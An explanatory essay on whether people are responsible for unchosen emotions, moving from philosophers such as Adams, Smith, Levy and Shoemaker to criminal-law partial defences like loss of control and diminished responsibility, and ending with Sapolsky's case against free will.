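Adams argued that we blame angry people for their anger, not only for what they do. If someone is furious with you for no good reason but never shouts at you or speaks ill of you, his restraint is to his credit, but his anger is still a fault. It may also stop him from thinking fairly about you. Adams also described a self-righteous man who behaves almost perfectly because he wants to be morally superior to someone else. We do not think this man should stop doing his duty, so we must be objecting to his attitude. Clare's case is similar, because she treated Beth kindly.

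A volitionist will look for the fault in Clare's past choices. Adams tested this strategy on ingratitude. Suppose you realise that you resent a woman who has made great sacrifices for you, because you hate being in anyone's debt. You may have treated her badly, but that was because you were already ungrateful. You also failed to fight your ingratitude, but you had not noticed it, and you are not to blame for that if you had no reason to suspect it, just as nobody is to blame for ignoring termites he had no reason to suspect. Perhaps you should have noticed. But you probably failed to because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth, and you did not choose that either. Each attempt to trace the fault to a choice leads to another fault that you did not choose.

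Even when a feeling results from a blameworthy choice, the choice may be too minor to explain how much we blame the person for the feeling. Adams imagined someone who imprudently stays in a bad situation until it has made him cynical and full of racist resentment. His imprudence is much less serious than his racism.

These examples show that volitionists cannot justify all the blame that people ordinarily assign. A volitionist can still consistently say that the ungrateful person is not to blame, but Adams relied on his readers finding that hard to accept.

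Critics told Adams that his view was unfair to people who acquire bad motives through heredity or a bad upbringing and struggle bravely against them. He replied that such a person deserves praise for her efforts as well as blame for her motives. He added that even the praise depends on her motive for making the effort, which she did not choose either. For example, he would deserve no credit for trying to get rid of an offensive attitude if he were only curious to see whether he could.

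Adams also separated blame from punishment. He thought no state, university or club should punish anyone just for an emotion, and that it is vindictive to keep reproaching someone who is already fighting a bad feeling. These limits on what other people may do to Clare remove much of the apparent unfairness.

He did not even regard our lack of control over our feelings as a defect. He argued that if people could make their feelings obey their principles, fanatics could easily manipulate them. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have followed his principles and turned Jim in.

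Adams still needed to explain why people are not to blame for every bad state they are in. He tentatively proposed that we are responsible for a state of mind if it is about something and we have it in response to information rich enough for us to appreciate that thing's moral importance. Hunger fails this test because it is a primitive response to a physical stimulus. Many of a small child's feelings fail it because the child has too little experience. Clare's pleasure passes, since she knows Beth and knows what the exam meant to her. It may be as physical as hunger, but she feels it because she understood what Beth told her.

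### Smith on contempt and headaches

Angela Smith tries to explain why people can be responsible for attitudes they did not choose. She set out her *rational relations view* in her dissertation, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility* (1999), and defended it against critics in later articles. In *Control, Responsibility, and Moral Assessment* (2008), she argues that people are responsible for whatever reflects their own judgements about reasons, because it then makes sense to ask them to justify it. These judgements may be hasty, and the person may never have put them into words.

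If a man feels contempt for his neighbour, we can ask him what is contemptible about her. If he has no good answer, he ought to reconsider his contempt. If he has a headache, we can ask what caused it, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify it.

Smith recalls being one of the shortest children in her class and once failing a hearing test. Both were mortifying, but neither was a fault, and she could only have accepted the results. By contrast, someone who calls her selfish challenges her to explain herself or admit that she was wrong. She points out that people constantly challenge one another about things they did not choose, for example by asking why someone is so angry about a minor slight or what he could possibly find funny.

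Smith thinks people can re-examine the grounds for a feeling, and that the feeling will usually change if the grounds turn out to be bad. She does not expect them to change their feelings at will. If someone asked Clare what was good about Beth's failure, she might honestly say that Beth had always found everything easy and that it was a relief to see her struggle. That answer would show what Clare cares about. If Beth heard it, she would be hurt by how little her hopes mattered to Clare.

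Smith's view is therefore compatible with the physical claim. Clare's pleasure can consist entirely of brain activity, as long as that activity is how she took in the news and welcomed it. A headache is also physical, but it does not reflect any opinion of hers.

### Scanlon and Hieronymi on being answerable

Smith built on the work of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people are responsible for their *judgment-sensitive attitudes*. An ideally rational person would have these attitudes when, and only when, she judged that there was enough reason for them. The category includes political views and fundamental values but not height or skin colour.

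Pamela Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, goes further and argues that beliefs are a central example of what we are responsible for *because* they are not voluntary. She starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that we can ask about any intentional action, "Why did you do that?", meaning what the person's reasons were. "For no reason" answers this question, just as "none" answers "How much money is in your pocket?" But someone without pockets would reject the question about money, and someone who didn't know she was doing something can reject the question of why she did it.

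Hieronymi thinks we can ask Anscombe's question whenever a person has settled something in her own mind. Someone who believes that it will rain, for example, has settled whether it will rain. Beliefs and similar attitudes therefore show what a person takes to be true, important or worthwhile, and Hieronymi thinks this is what we respond to when we resent or blame someone. An attitude that people could adopt at will would not show this. If the man offered a thousand pounds to be angry at a stranger could simply become angry, his anger would show what he thought of the money, not the stranger.

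On this account, Clare is not excused just because she did not choose her pleasure. If she could have chosen it, for example to win a bet, Beth could learn much less about her from it. But Hieronymi writes mainly about belief, and it is less clear that feeling a rush of pleasure involves settling any question. It may only show how the news first struck Clare, before she had made up her mind.

*Deliberative Control and Eliminativism about Reasons for Emotions* raises the more radical objection that there are no reasons for or against emotions. It argues that a fact can be a reason for an attitude only if a person could reach the attitude by deliberating about the fact, and that people cannot control their emotions in this way. If this is right, we can ask Clare to justify her beliefs and actions, but not her pleasure.

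Emotions do respond to information, however. If Beth rang back to say that she had misread the letter and had passed, Clare's pleasure would vanish. The eliminativist could reply that only Clare's belief responds to evidence, and that her pleasure is merely an effect of that belief. But a better friend could believe the same things about the exam and feel only sorrow. She and Clare would differ in what they care about, and Smith wants to ask Clare about what she cares about.

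### The same pleasure with a different history

Suppose instead that Clare has just come from the dentist, and a sedative is making everything seem delightful. She would have been pleased by any news, so her pleasure is no evidence of her attitude to Beth. Smith and Adams have no reason to blame her, and a volitionist would blame her only if she had taken the drug irresponsibly. A different drug might make her less guarded, so that she feels an envy she has had for years. The drug would then explain why she feels the envy that afternoon, but not why she is envious.

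Smith also imagines a man hypnotised into thinking "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings. Jones is his best friend, and the thought baffles him. Smith says the man is not to blame, because the thought does not reflect his own view of Jones and it would make no sense to ask him to defend it.

The philosophers disagree more sharply about habits. Suppose Clare's parents compared their children's marks at every meal, and she now automatically treats other people's successes as her own defeats. A volitionist will ask whether she ever had a fair chance to notice this habit and change it. Smith separates responsibility for becoming a certain kind of person from responsibility for the judgements one makes now. On Smith's view, Clare may not be responsible for becoming so competitive, but she is responsible for welcoming Beth's failure. Smith allows that people who had a bad start in life may deserve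 milder criticism, because it is harder for them to appreciate other people's claims.

In another version, Beth once passed off Clare's work as her own and never apologised, and after years of thinking about it Clare has concluded that Beth deserves a setback. Even a volitionist will probably hold Clare responsible for her pleasure, since she has had plenty of time to reconsider. But she may have a good defence. For Smith, being responsible for an attitude means being open to praise or blame for it, so Clare may be responsible and still deserve little blame. If she said that her pleasure was only chemistry, she would give up the chance to argue that Beth had earned the setback.

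The case is hardest when Clare's pleasure persists against her judgement. She believes Beth deserved to pass and is ashamed of herself, but she still feels the same small thrill whenever someone mentions the exam. If she has done all she can to get rid of it, a volitionist will excuse her. Adams would blame her for the feeling, praise her for resisting it, and tell other people to leave her alone. Smith would say Clare has two conflicting attitudes and is answerable for both, just as someone who fears spiders while believing them harmless is answerable for the fear and the belief.

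### Levy on the bad and the blameworthy

Levy can agree that Clare's pleasure reveals a flaw in her, but he denies that noticing the flaw is the same as blaming her for it. Even his opponents accept that a person can have a fault without being to blame for it, for example when a brief mental illness has made him cruel.

Levy's strongest cases involve changes to the brain. Phineas Gage was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and afterwards he became dissolute and antisocial. As Levy reads him, Scanlon thinks that people are responsible for a new character if the change is permanent and they do not reject their new attitudes. Levy imagines a wicked neuroscientist who makes a man callous by removing some of his brain tissue. If the change is permanent, on Scanlon's view the man is blameworthy for his new attitudes. If the neuroscientist soon reverses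 the operation, the man was never blameworthy. Whether he is to blame today would then depend on whether the removed tissue survives until it can be put back tomorrow.

This is a serious problem for anyone who considers only the judgements a person has now. A defender of Smith's approach could add that the person must have acquired her values in a normal way, whether or not she chose them. That condition would excuse the neuroscientist's victim, and probably Gage, but not Clare, who acquired her competitiveness the way most people acquire their values.

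Levy also objects that responsibility for an attitude requires more than that attitudes respond to reasons *in principle*. Cars are controllable in principle, but a driver whose steering wheel has come off has no control. He imagines Martians who, like most intelligent species, can change their height by changing their judgements. They might wrongly conclude that humans are responsible for being short, because height generally responds to judgement, though human height does not. The analogy counts most strongly against Smith in the version where Clare's pleasure persists whatever she thinks. In the original version, her pleasure might well respond to an honest conversation about why she felt it.

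Levy is also unpersuaded by Smith's argument from everyday demands for justification. He thinks that when we challenge someone's attitude, we point out a fault that she can now begin to correct. She may be responsible for it from then on, but this does not show she was responsible before.

Levy makes a similar point about apologies. Smith once forgot a friend's birthday and felt she owed the friend an apology, though she had not chosen to forget. Levy replies that a passenger who treads on someone's foot on a crowded train says "Sorry, I lost my balance" to show that he meant no harm, not to accept blame. This explanation fits a forgotten birthday better than it fits Clare, who cannot truthfully deny ill will towards the other person, as the passenger can.

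Smith agrees that we can call a dog vicious or a toddler bratty without blaming them, because neither can give or weigh reasons. She thinks treating a normal adult this way is a mistake, because it means managing him instead of reasoning with him. Her example is Robert Alton Harris, who suffered terrible abuse as a child and later murdered two young men. She argues that calling Harris morally flawed but not responsible denies that he was responsible for what he thought. She concludes that blaming people for their moral faults is more respectful than pitying them.

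This reply works well for Clare, who knows what a friend should feel, but less well for someone who cannot understand why other people's pain matters. Levy argues that a psychopath who cannot grasp this no more defies morality than a tsunami does.

### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that people in these disputes confuse different kinds of responsibility, and he distinguishes three in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A feeling is *attributable* to someone if it expresses her character. She is *answerable* for it if we can ask for her reasons. She is *accountable* for something if she has broken a basic demand of a relationship and others may hold her to account, for instance by expressing anger. These kinds of responsibility concern the person's character, judgement and regard for others, according to a review of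 his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not another.

Shoemaker's examples include the mother of a serial killer, who thinks her son is worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker considers it pointless to ask her to justify her love, because it is not based on reasons, but he thinks it still shows what kind of person she is. The persistent version of Clare's pleasure might be similar. She cannot justify it, but it reveals an envious streak.

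In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, Smith (2012) argues that being answerable is the only kind of moral responsibility. She suspects that the mother's love does have reasons behind it. A woman who had given the baby up for adoption at birth would probably not feel the same way, so the love seems to depend on the years mother and son spent together. Smith admits she cannot prove this.

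Smith's objection to attributability is more persuasive. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can shape nearly everything a person does, but nobody calls a patient a coward when terror of contamination keeps her indoors. If a man fails to visit a friend in hospital, people may call him disloyal, but they will take it back when they learn that he has a severe form of the disorder. Smith concludes that we make such criticisms of people only when we consider them answerable.

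Smith also denies that accountability is separate from answerability. Shoemaker contrasts two husbands, one who gives his wife carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them, and one who has several affairs. The first wife is quietly disappointed, while the second swings a golf club at her husband. Smith replies that the first wife might eventually lose her temper too, although her husband had done nothing new. On her view, the affairs are a worse offence, but both husbands are answerable in the same way.

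In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) defends Smith's position on feelings that people cannot justify. He borrows Anscombe's remark that the question "Why?" can be appropriate even when "the answer is that there is no answer." If a friend asks Clare why she is still glad about the exam, she might say, "I don't know. There's nothing to be glad about." She has accepted that her gladness needs a reason and admitted that it has none, which nobody would do when asked about a headache.

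Smith does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias, however, and she admits she has not fully explained how to tell a phobia from an ordinary fear that conflicts with a person's judgement. Hubbs's suggestion does not provide a test either, since a person with a phobia may also say there is nothing to be afraid of.

### Which emotions can people answer for?

Greenberg (2010) finds this approach attractive but doubts that it covers every emotion. Anger often fades when a person learns that nobody meant any harm, but startle and disgust may not respond to reasons in this way. He suggests that people may be responsible only for certain kinds of emotion, though he sees that the line will be hard to draw because humans share many emotions with other animals. Being physical does not distinguish the two kinds, since being startled and enjoying a friend's failure are both bodily processes.

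According to Shoemaker's *Empathic Control?* (2022), philosophers used to understand control as voluntary control, which people exercise by choosing. Many now also recognise *evaluative control*, which people exercise over their attitudes by judging things to be good or bad. On this usage, Smith does not deny that responsibility requires control. She thinks Clare's own evaluations provide it.

Some recent philosophers of emotion combine this idea with volitionism, holding people directly responsible for the evaluations in their emotions and indirectly responsible for how they manage those emotions. Clare would be responsible for her pleasure and, separately, for whether she spent the evening enjoying it. Others hold people responsible mainly for the concerns and habits of attention they build up over many years, so for them the version with the competitive childhood matters most.

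Fernando Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that the most basic disagreement in this field is about the role of deserved harm. If blaming Clare means thinking she deserves to suffer for her pleasure, it is reasonable to ask first whether she could have avoided feeling it. If blaming her means only that Beth would be right to feel hurt and trust her less, it matters much less whether Clare could have avoided the feeling.

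## Does a bodily cause excuse what someone does in anger or fear?

Criminal courts try people for what they do, so no court would try Clare for enjoying Beth's failure. But courts often have to decide whether an emotion makes someone less guilty of an act. In England and the United States, a person who kills in a rage may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder if the provocation was serious enough. Lawyers call this a *partial defence*, because the jury still convicts the killer of manslaughter. According to the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation on reforming the law of England and Wales, partial defences exist mainly to spare less culpable killers the life sentence that judges must impose for murder.

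American lawyers call the traditional version of this defence "heat of passion." Percy, Hoffmann and Sherman, in *"Sticky Metaphors" and the Persistence of the Traditional Voluntary Manslaughter Doctrine*, look to language to explain why it has changed so little. The metaphor of heat is at least as old as Aristotle's definition of anger, which includes boiling blood. It suggests that anger excuses people because it physically forces them to act.

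### Two conceptions of emotion in criminal law

In 1996 the American legal scholar Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum argued that judges talk about emotion using a *mechanistic conception* but decide cases using an *evaluative conception*. Kahan summarises their argument in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Perplexed–once more–by "emotions in criminal law," Part 2*. On the mechanistic conception, an emotion is a surge of feeling without thought, and it excuses a person to the extent that it takes away his control. On the evaluative conception, an emotion expresses his view of what matters, so other people can judge it reasonable or unreasonable. It lessens his guilt only if that view is appropriate for someone in his situation.

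Kahan's main examples are rulings by Oklahoma's highest criminal court about men who discovered adultery. The judges wrote of mental shock and the "unseating of reason," which sounds mechanistic. But they reserved their sympathy for a man of good character with high ideals about marriage, and denied it to a "rounder and libertine." The libertine might have been just as shaken, so the judges must have cared about more than how badly the news shook a man. Courts also refused to reduce the charge for a man who killed his mistress's lover, even though his physical reaction could be as strong as a husband's, reasoning that a mistress, unlike a wife, was not his to control.

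Judges have been equally unsympathetic to bad tempers. In *Hiding from Humanity*, Nussbaum describes the case of Frank Small, who quarrelled with a man in a saloon, followed him into the street and shot him in the head. Small argued that some people take longer than others to calm down. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court replied that a violent temper came from "a neglect of self-culture that is inexcusable." Aristotle would have agreed, since he thought people helped make their own characters. On the mechanistic conception, though, Small's temper should have counted in his favour, because it gave him less control.

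Kahan and Nussbaum did not endorse the values in the adultery cases. An English chief justice called adultery "the highest invasion of property" in 1707, and few people would now defend that reason for reducing a murder charge. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Crimes of Passion* notes that men who attacked women have benefited disproportionately from the heat of passion defence. Kahan and Nussbaum thought judges should evaluate emotions openly, so that others could criticise the judges' values. They also thought their theory explained why the law changes with social norms. A theory about the force of passion does not explain this, since people presumably get no less angry as norms change.

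In *Two Conceptions of Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law*, Kahan (2011) called his later doubts about the theory "a qualification bordering on confession of error." His doubts arose from research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to see facts in a way that suits one's values. In one experiment, Kahan and others showed people a video of a protest. They told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion, and others that the protesters opposed the US military's ban on openly gay soldiers. Whether viewers saw the protesters as obstructing and threatening people depended heavily on whether the viewers sympathised with the cause.

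Jurors in a murder trial might likewise be sincerely trying to work out whether a man lost control, but find this easier to believe if they share his outrage. If so, they believe the mechanistic language and aren't using it to cover a moral judgement. Telling them to evaluate emotions openly might then change little. But in 2015 Kahan wrote that this second position probably wasn't adequate either, and that the first might have been right after all.

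Garvey (2024), in *Provocation, Perception, Passion*, has a different objection. He thinks Kahan and Nussbaum assume that passion disturbs a killer's reason without incapacitating it. In his view, such a person has not lost self-control. On Garvey's own theory, a provoked killer was so overcome that he could not have formed any intention except to kill. This would normally excuse him completely, but if he is disposed to see serious wrongs where there are none, he forfeits the whole excuse and is guilty of murder. Otherwise he forfeits part of it and is guilty of manslaughter.

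Garvey's theory explains why both control and values matter to the verdict. But he makes a very strong claim, that anger leaves people unable to form another intention. A furious man who would have put down the knife if his daughter had walked in could have formed another intention, yet juries convict men like him of manslaughter too.

### An unreasonable act from a reasonable emotion

Lawyers distinguish an excuse from a justification. Someone who kills in self-defence is usually justified, meaning she was entitled to do it. Someone with an excuse admits the act was wrong but denies that she deserves the usual blame. This distinction causes trouble for the evaluative conception, because if a killer's anger was reasonable, it may seem to follow that the killing was reasonable too.

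Gardner (2009) argues in *The Logic of Excuses and the Rationality of Emotions* that a reasonable emotion can lead to an unreasonable act. A man who has been belittled for years may be right to be furious and still retaliate far too harshly. To explain how, Gardner borrows Robert Adams's example of Jack, an art lover who visits the cathedral at Chartres. Jack is so enthusiastic that he stays all day, misses his dinner and has to drive at night, which he hates. He should have left earlier, but if he had been the sort of person who leaves on time, he would have enjoyed the cathedral much less. His enthusiasm is reasonable as a whole, though it makes him do some unreasonable things.

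Similarly, it is good for the hiker to be someone who feels a strong urge to run from bears, even if the urge leads her to abandon a companion with a sprained ankle. On Gardner's account, if she is excused, it is because her fear was reasonable, and she need not claim that she was right to run. He accepts that some wrongs are too serious for any excuse.

Gardner thinks Kahan and Nussbaum contrast the two conceptions more sharply than they need to, but he mostly sides with the evaluative one. He holds that someone who offers an excuse is asserting his responsibility and claiming to have been as reasonable as anyone could expect, whereas J. L. Austin and H. L. A. Hart held that such a person is casting doubt on his responsibility. On Gardner's view, "it was only chemistry" is a poor excuse for most angry people, because to use it they would have to stop saying that they had good reason to be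 angry.

### Loss of control and extreme emotional disturbance

English judges developed a defence of provocation, which required that a reasonable person might have done the same. Parliament replaced it in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* with a partial defence called *loss of control*. Some American states follow the Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a killing that would otherwise be murder is manslaughter if the killer acted under an extreme mental or emotional disturbance that had a reasonable explanation or excuse.

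| What jurors consider | Loss of control (England and Wales) | Extreme disturbance (Model Penal Code) |
|---|---|---|
| The killer's state | Loss of self-control, whether sudden or not | Extreme mental or emotional disturbance |
| Its cause | Fear of serious violence, or extremely grave words or acts that gave the killer a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged | Anything that supplies a reasonable explanation or excuse |
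| The standard of comparison | Someone of the killer's sex and age, in the killer's circumstances, with normal tolerance and self-restraint | Someone in the killer's situation who believes what the killer believes |
| Sexual infidelity | Not a trigger in itself | May be part of the explanation |
| Considered revenge | Rules out the defence | No specific rule |

Suppose Martin is taking steroids for a lung disease. They make him irritable, and he has slept badly for a week. One evening his wife, Ruth, tells him that she is having an affair with his brother and is moving out. He grabs a kitchen knife and kills her.

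In England, Martin would probably be guilty of murder. Jurors might accept that he lost self-control, which the Court of Appeal has described as losing the ability to act on one's considered judgement or to reason normally. But they would have to disregard the infidelity as a trigger, and few people would consider the end of a marriage extremely grave in the sense the Act requires. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that jurors may still consider infidelity as context when there is another trigger. If Ruth had also said she had known for years that Martin's brother was abusing their son, Martin might have one.

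The jurors would then ask whether a man of Martin's age with normal tolerance and self-restraint might have reacted in a similar way. In answering, they would have to disregard the steroids that made him quick to anger, because the Act excludes circumstances that matter only for their effect on a person's general capacity for tolerance. However, once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

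Martin would have a better chance in a state that follows the Model Penal Code. Jurors could consider the affair, his exhaustion and perhaps the steroids, because the drafters meant a person's "situation" to include things like shock from an injury, though not peculiar moral beliefs. They wrote that the question is ultimately whether the killer's loss of self-control would "arouse sympathy in the ordinary citizen." So these jurors evaluate the emotion too, but with less guidance.

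Critics think this helps violent men too much. Garvey quotes the law professor Victoria Nourse, who wrote in 1997 that the Code leads to a murder law that is "both illiberal and often perverse." Nourse found that men were using the defence when their partners had only left them or wanted to leave. But judges don't have to accept such explanations. In 1980 New York's highest court upheld the murder conviction of Victor Casassa, who had killed a neighbour after she rejected him. The judges accepted that he was extremely disturbed, but not that his disturbance had a reasonable explanation.

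Another problem is how much of a killer's own outlook jurors should take into account. Witmer-Rich (2018), in *The Heat of Passion and Blameworthy Reasons to Be Angry*, discusses killers from cultural or religious minorities who took offence at something that would not offend most jurors. He proposes asking whether the killer's reasons for anger were blameworthy. A man enraged out of contempt for gay people would normally fail this test, however genuine his rage.

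Judy Norman's husband beat her for years, forced her into prostitution and often threatened to kill her. One night she took her baby to her mother's house, came back with a pistol and shot him while he slept. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that the jury had not needed to consider self-defence, because the evidence did not show a reasonable fear of *imminent* death or serious injury. Nussbaum points out that the lawyers on both sides argued about whether Norman's fear was reasonable, and that nobody suggested fear is an impulse that cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

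Under the English Act, fear of serious violence can be a trigger, and the loss of control need not be sudden. A woman in Norman's position would still have to have lost self-control, and jurors might doubt that she had because she first took the baby to safety. Clough (2010), in *Loss of self-control as a defence*, notes that the government was responding to a 2006 Law Commission report, which had recommended a defence that did not require loss of self-control. Someone who kills because she sees no other way to survive may be frightened and still think clearly, so the requirement fits the idea of anger as an explosion better than it fits her case.

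English law may soon change again. In June 2026 the Law Commission proposed dividing murder into two degrees, with first-degree murder requiring an intention to kill. If a partial defence succeeded, the verdict would be "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter, and the judge could choose a sentence up to life imprisonment. The public would then know from the verdict both that the killer meant to kill and that he was less culpable than other murderers. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*, the consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and papers on the defences and sentencing should follow in summer 2027. The 2009 rules apply until Parliament changes them.

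### The drugged coffee in R v Kingston

In Martin's case the drug shortened a temper he already had. The English courts considered a more extreme version of the problem in *R v Kingston*, which concerned sexual desire instead of anger. Business rivals of Barry Kingston wanted material to blackmail him with. A man working for them drugged a fifteen-year-old boy, invited Kingston to abuse the boy while he was unconscious, and photographed the abuse. Kingston was already attracted to boys. He claimed that the man had also drugged his coffee, and that he would otherwise have resisted the attraction.

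The trial judge told the jurors that a drugged intention is still an intention, and they convicted Kingston of indecent assault. The Court of Appeal overturned the verdict in 1993. Its judges thought a man is not at fault if someone secretly gives him a drug that makes him lose his self-control and form an intention he would not otherwise have formed. In 1994 the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored the conviction. Lord Mustill found no support in earlier cases for such a defence. He also worried that people could easily fake the defence, and that experts would struggle to tell jurors how much a drug had weakened a particular person's inhibitions. A judge could take the drugging into account when sentencing.

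If Kingston's story was true, this result is partly unfair. He may have controlled his desire for years, and someone else deliberately took away part of his ability to do so. But the drug didn't give him the desire or stop him from knowing what he was doing and to whom. Clare was in a similar position when a drug made her less guarded and she felt an envy she had had for years. But her envy harmed nobody, and Kingston had a far stronger reason to stop.

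A drug or illness can also leave a person with no intention at all. The Conversation contrasts Brian, who broke a promise so he could watch a film, with Brianna, who broke the same promise because a seizure left her unable to move. We can't tell from her failure how much she cared. English courts can acquit in such cases. In 1973 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of William Quick, a diabetic nurse who had attacked a patient. Quick said he remembered nothing, and the judges held that the jury should have considered whether insulin had lowered his blood sugar so far that he was not acting voluntarily.

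### Premenstrual syndrome in the English courts

In the early 1980s, English lawyers began to argue that hormones had reduced the responsibility of women who committed violent crimes. Sandie Craddock, a barmaid with more than thirty previous convictions, stabbed another barmaid to death. Her diaries and records suggested that her violence and suicide attempts followed a monthly pattern. Katharina Dalton, a doctor who specialised in premenstrual syndrome, testified that Craddock had a severe form of it and could control herself when she took the hormone progesterone. The court convicted Craddock of manslaughter on the ground of *diminished responsibility*, a partial defence for people with a mental abnormality, and put her on probation on condition that she kept taking progesterone.

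Craddock, by then using the name Smith, later threatened to kill a police officer after her dose had been reduced. She could not rely on diminished responsibility again, because it applies only to murder. Her lawyers asked the courts to treat premenstrual syndrome as a complete defence to the new charges, but the Court of Appeal refused. She went back on probation.

In 1981 another court accepted a plea of diminished responsibility from Christine English, who had driven her car into her lover after a quarrel, crushing him against a post. Dalton said that English had premenstrual syndrome and had made it worse by going for hours without food. The judge gave her a conditional discharge instead of a prison sentence and banned her from driving for a year.

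The monthly pattern in Craddock's records was some evidence that her condition affected her violence. But most women with premenstrual symptoms never attack anyone, so a diagnosis alone could not show that she was unable to stop herself. Later trials found progesterone no better than a placebo for premenstrual symptoms, which undermines Dalton's explanation even if Craddock did improve while taking it. Feminist critics feared that the cases would encourage people to regard all women as less responsible for one week in four. The fear was reasonable, because anyone who thinks hormones excuse behaviour simply by causing it has no obvious reason to excuse only Craddock.

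Since 2010, juries in England and Wales have applied a stricter test of diminished responsibility. According to the official notes on the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, the killer must have had an abnormality of mental functioning arising from a recognised medical condition. The abnormality must have substantially impaired the killer's ability to understand what they were doing, form a rational judgement or exercise self-control, and it must have contributed significantly to the killing. A hormone or drug therefore matters only through its effect on those abilities. Martin could use this defence if the steroids had caused a psychosis, but probably not if they had only made him irritable.

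### Morse on causes and excuses

The American lawyer and psychologist Stephen Morse has argued for decades against the belief that a cause, especially an abnormal one, is in itself an excuse. He calls this belief the *fundamental psycholegal error*. In *Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility* (2006), he attributed this error to people who think that a brain scan alone can show that someone is not responsible.

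Morse points out that all behaviour has causes, so if having a cause were enough to excuse an act, nobody would be responsible for anything. Some philosophers accept that conclusion on other grounds, but a lawyer can't rely on it to excuse one client. Courts excuse some people and not others, so they must be using a different test. Morse thinks it is mainly whether the person could understand and be guided by reasons. We excuse young children because they can't yet do this well, even though nothing abnormal caused their immaturity. He also accepts that threats can excuse a person by leaving her with an unfairly hard choice.

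On this view, an abnormal cause is no more of an excuse than a normal one. A man who becomes more generous after a small stroke may know exactly what he is giving away and why, and his friends need not treat his gifts as accidents. If the stroke leaves him unable to follow a bank statement, they have reason to step in. His brain is damaged in both cases, but only the second involves the loss of an ability that affects whether he is responsible for the gifts.

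Morse is more doubtful about claims that someone understood everything and still could not control himself. It is very hard to tell whether a person could not resist an impulse or did not resist it. He suspects that most convincing cases involve a failure of reasoning, as when a craving or panic keeps a person from thinking about anything else. The man who panicked in the burning house fits this pattern, since he could not take in the directions a firefighter was shouting.

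### A brain tumour as evidence

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the most discussed case of this kind in 2003. A 40-year-old schoolteacher with no history of sexual interest in children began secretly collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme for sexual addiction instead of going to prison. The programme expelled him after he propositioned staff and other patients.

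The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache and a fear that he would rape his landlady. Doctors found a tumour the size of an egg pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the eyes that helps control behaviour. After surgeons removed it, he completed a treatment programme and returned home. Some months later the headaches came back and he began collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and surgeons removed it a second time.

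The man's behaviour appeared, stopped and returned with the tumour, which is good evidence that the tumour contributed to it. On Morse's argument, this does not settle whether he was responsible. Men without tumours can also be sexually attracted to children, and we still expect them not to act on the attraction, though they did not choose it either. The man told his doctors that he had known his behaviour was wrong. He also hid it, which suggests that he could still respond to at least one reason, the risk of being found out.

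However, a bodily cause can be evidence that a person's capacities were damaged, even if it is not an excuse in itself. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex often makes people impulsive, and neurological tests found other problems in this man, including difficulty copying drawings. He also kept propositioning people in the treatment programme, although he needed to behave well there to stay out of prison. Few people ignore a reason that strong if they can act on it. Knowing about the tumour makes it more plausible that he was badly impaired, rather than that he just didn't care.

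How much he was impaired is still uncertain, and it might have differed from one act to another. He may have been unable to stop himself from making a crude remark to a nurse but able to resist buying pornography, which took some planning. A brain scan can show where the tumour was but not what he could have resisted at a given moment, so doctors and jurors also need to know how he behaved when he had strong reasons to stop.

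Testimony from Martin's colleagues could help or hurt him. If they say that since starting the steroids he has lost track of conversations and screamed at strangers who had done nothing, that would support the claim that the drug had damaged his judgement and not merely made him irritable. But if they say that he was short-tempered only with Ruth and always polite to his manager, the jury would have good reason to think that he could control his temper when he wanted to, even if his steroid level were the same.

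## If everything we feel and do has a physical cause, is anyone responsible?

Courts excuse a few defendants because something has damaged their ability to reason or to control themselves. A more radical argument would excuse everyone, on the grounds that whatever a person feels or does has physical causes, and those causes trace back to events before the person was born. This is the hardest form of the excuse claim to answer, because it doesn't rely on emotions being special.

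Many people who argue this way accept *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. They conclude that nobody has *free will*, which philosophers usually define as the kind of control a person needs to deserve praise or blame.

### Sapolsky on luck

The Stanford neurobiologist Robert Sapolsky made the best-known recent case against free will in his book *Determined: A Science of Life Without Free Will* (2023). Suppose a man loses his temper with a waiter. The causes include his hormone levels that morning, any past trauma, his parents' income, conditions in his mother's womb, his genes, and whether his ancestors were farmers or herders. He chose none of these, and Sapolsky concludes that people are the product of "cumulative biological and environmental luck, over which we had no control."

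Sapolsky imagines a graduation ceremony where a member of the grounds crew is emptying the rubbish bins. He argues that if this man and one of the graduates had swapped genes, womb and childhood, the graduate would now be collecting the rubbish. Sapolsky thinks people have already accepted this idea in some cases. For example, they stopped blaming people for having epilepsy when they understood its causes. He would extend the same attitude to everyone, and thinks hating a person for what they have done is as absurd as hating the sky for storming. He would still confine dangerous people, roughly as doctors quarantine the infectious, but not because they deserve to suffer.

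In a review of *Determined*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that the example of epilepsy does not generalise. Doctors discovered that seizures have a kind of cause that takes away the patient's control. A seizure differs in identifiable ways from the brain activity involved in weighing up a decision, so the fact that both have causes is no reason to treat them alike. Fischer also thinks the story of the graduate only illustrates determinism. If determinism is true, swapping all the causes would swap the outcomes, but showing that neither person acts freely requires a further argument.

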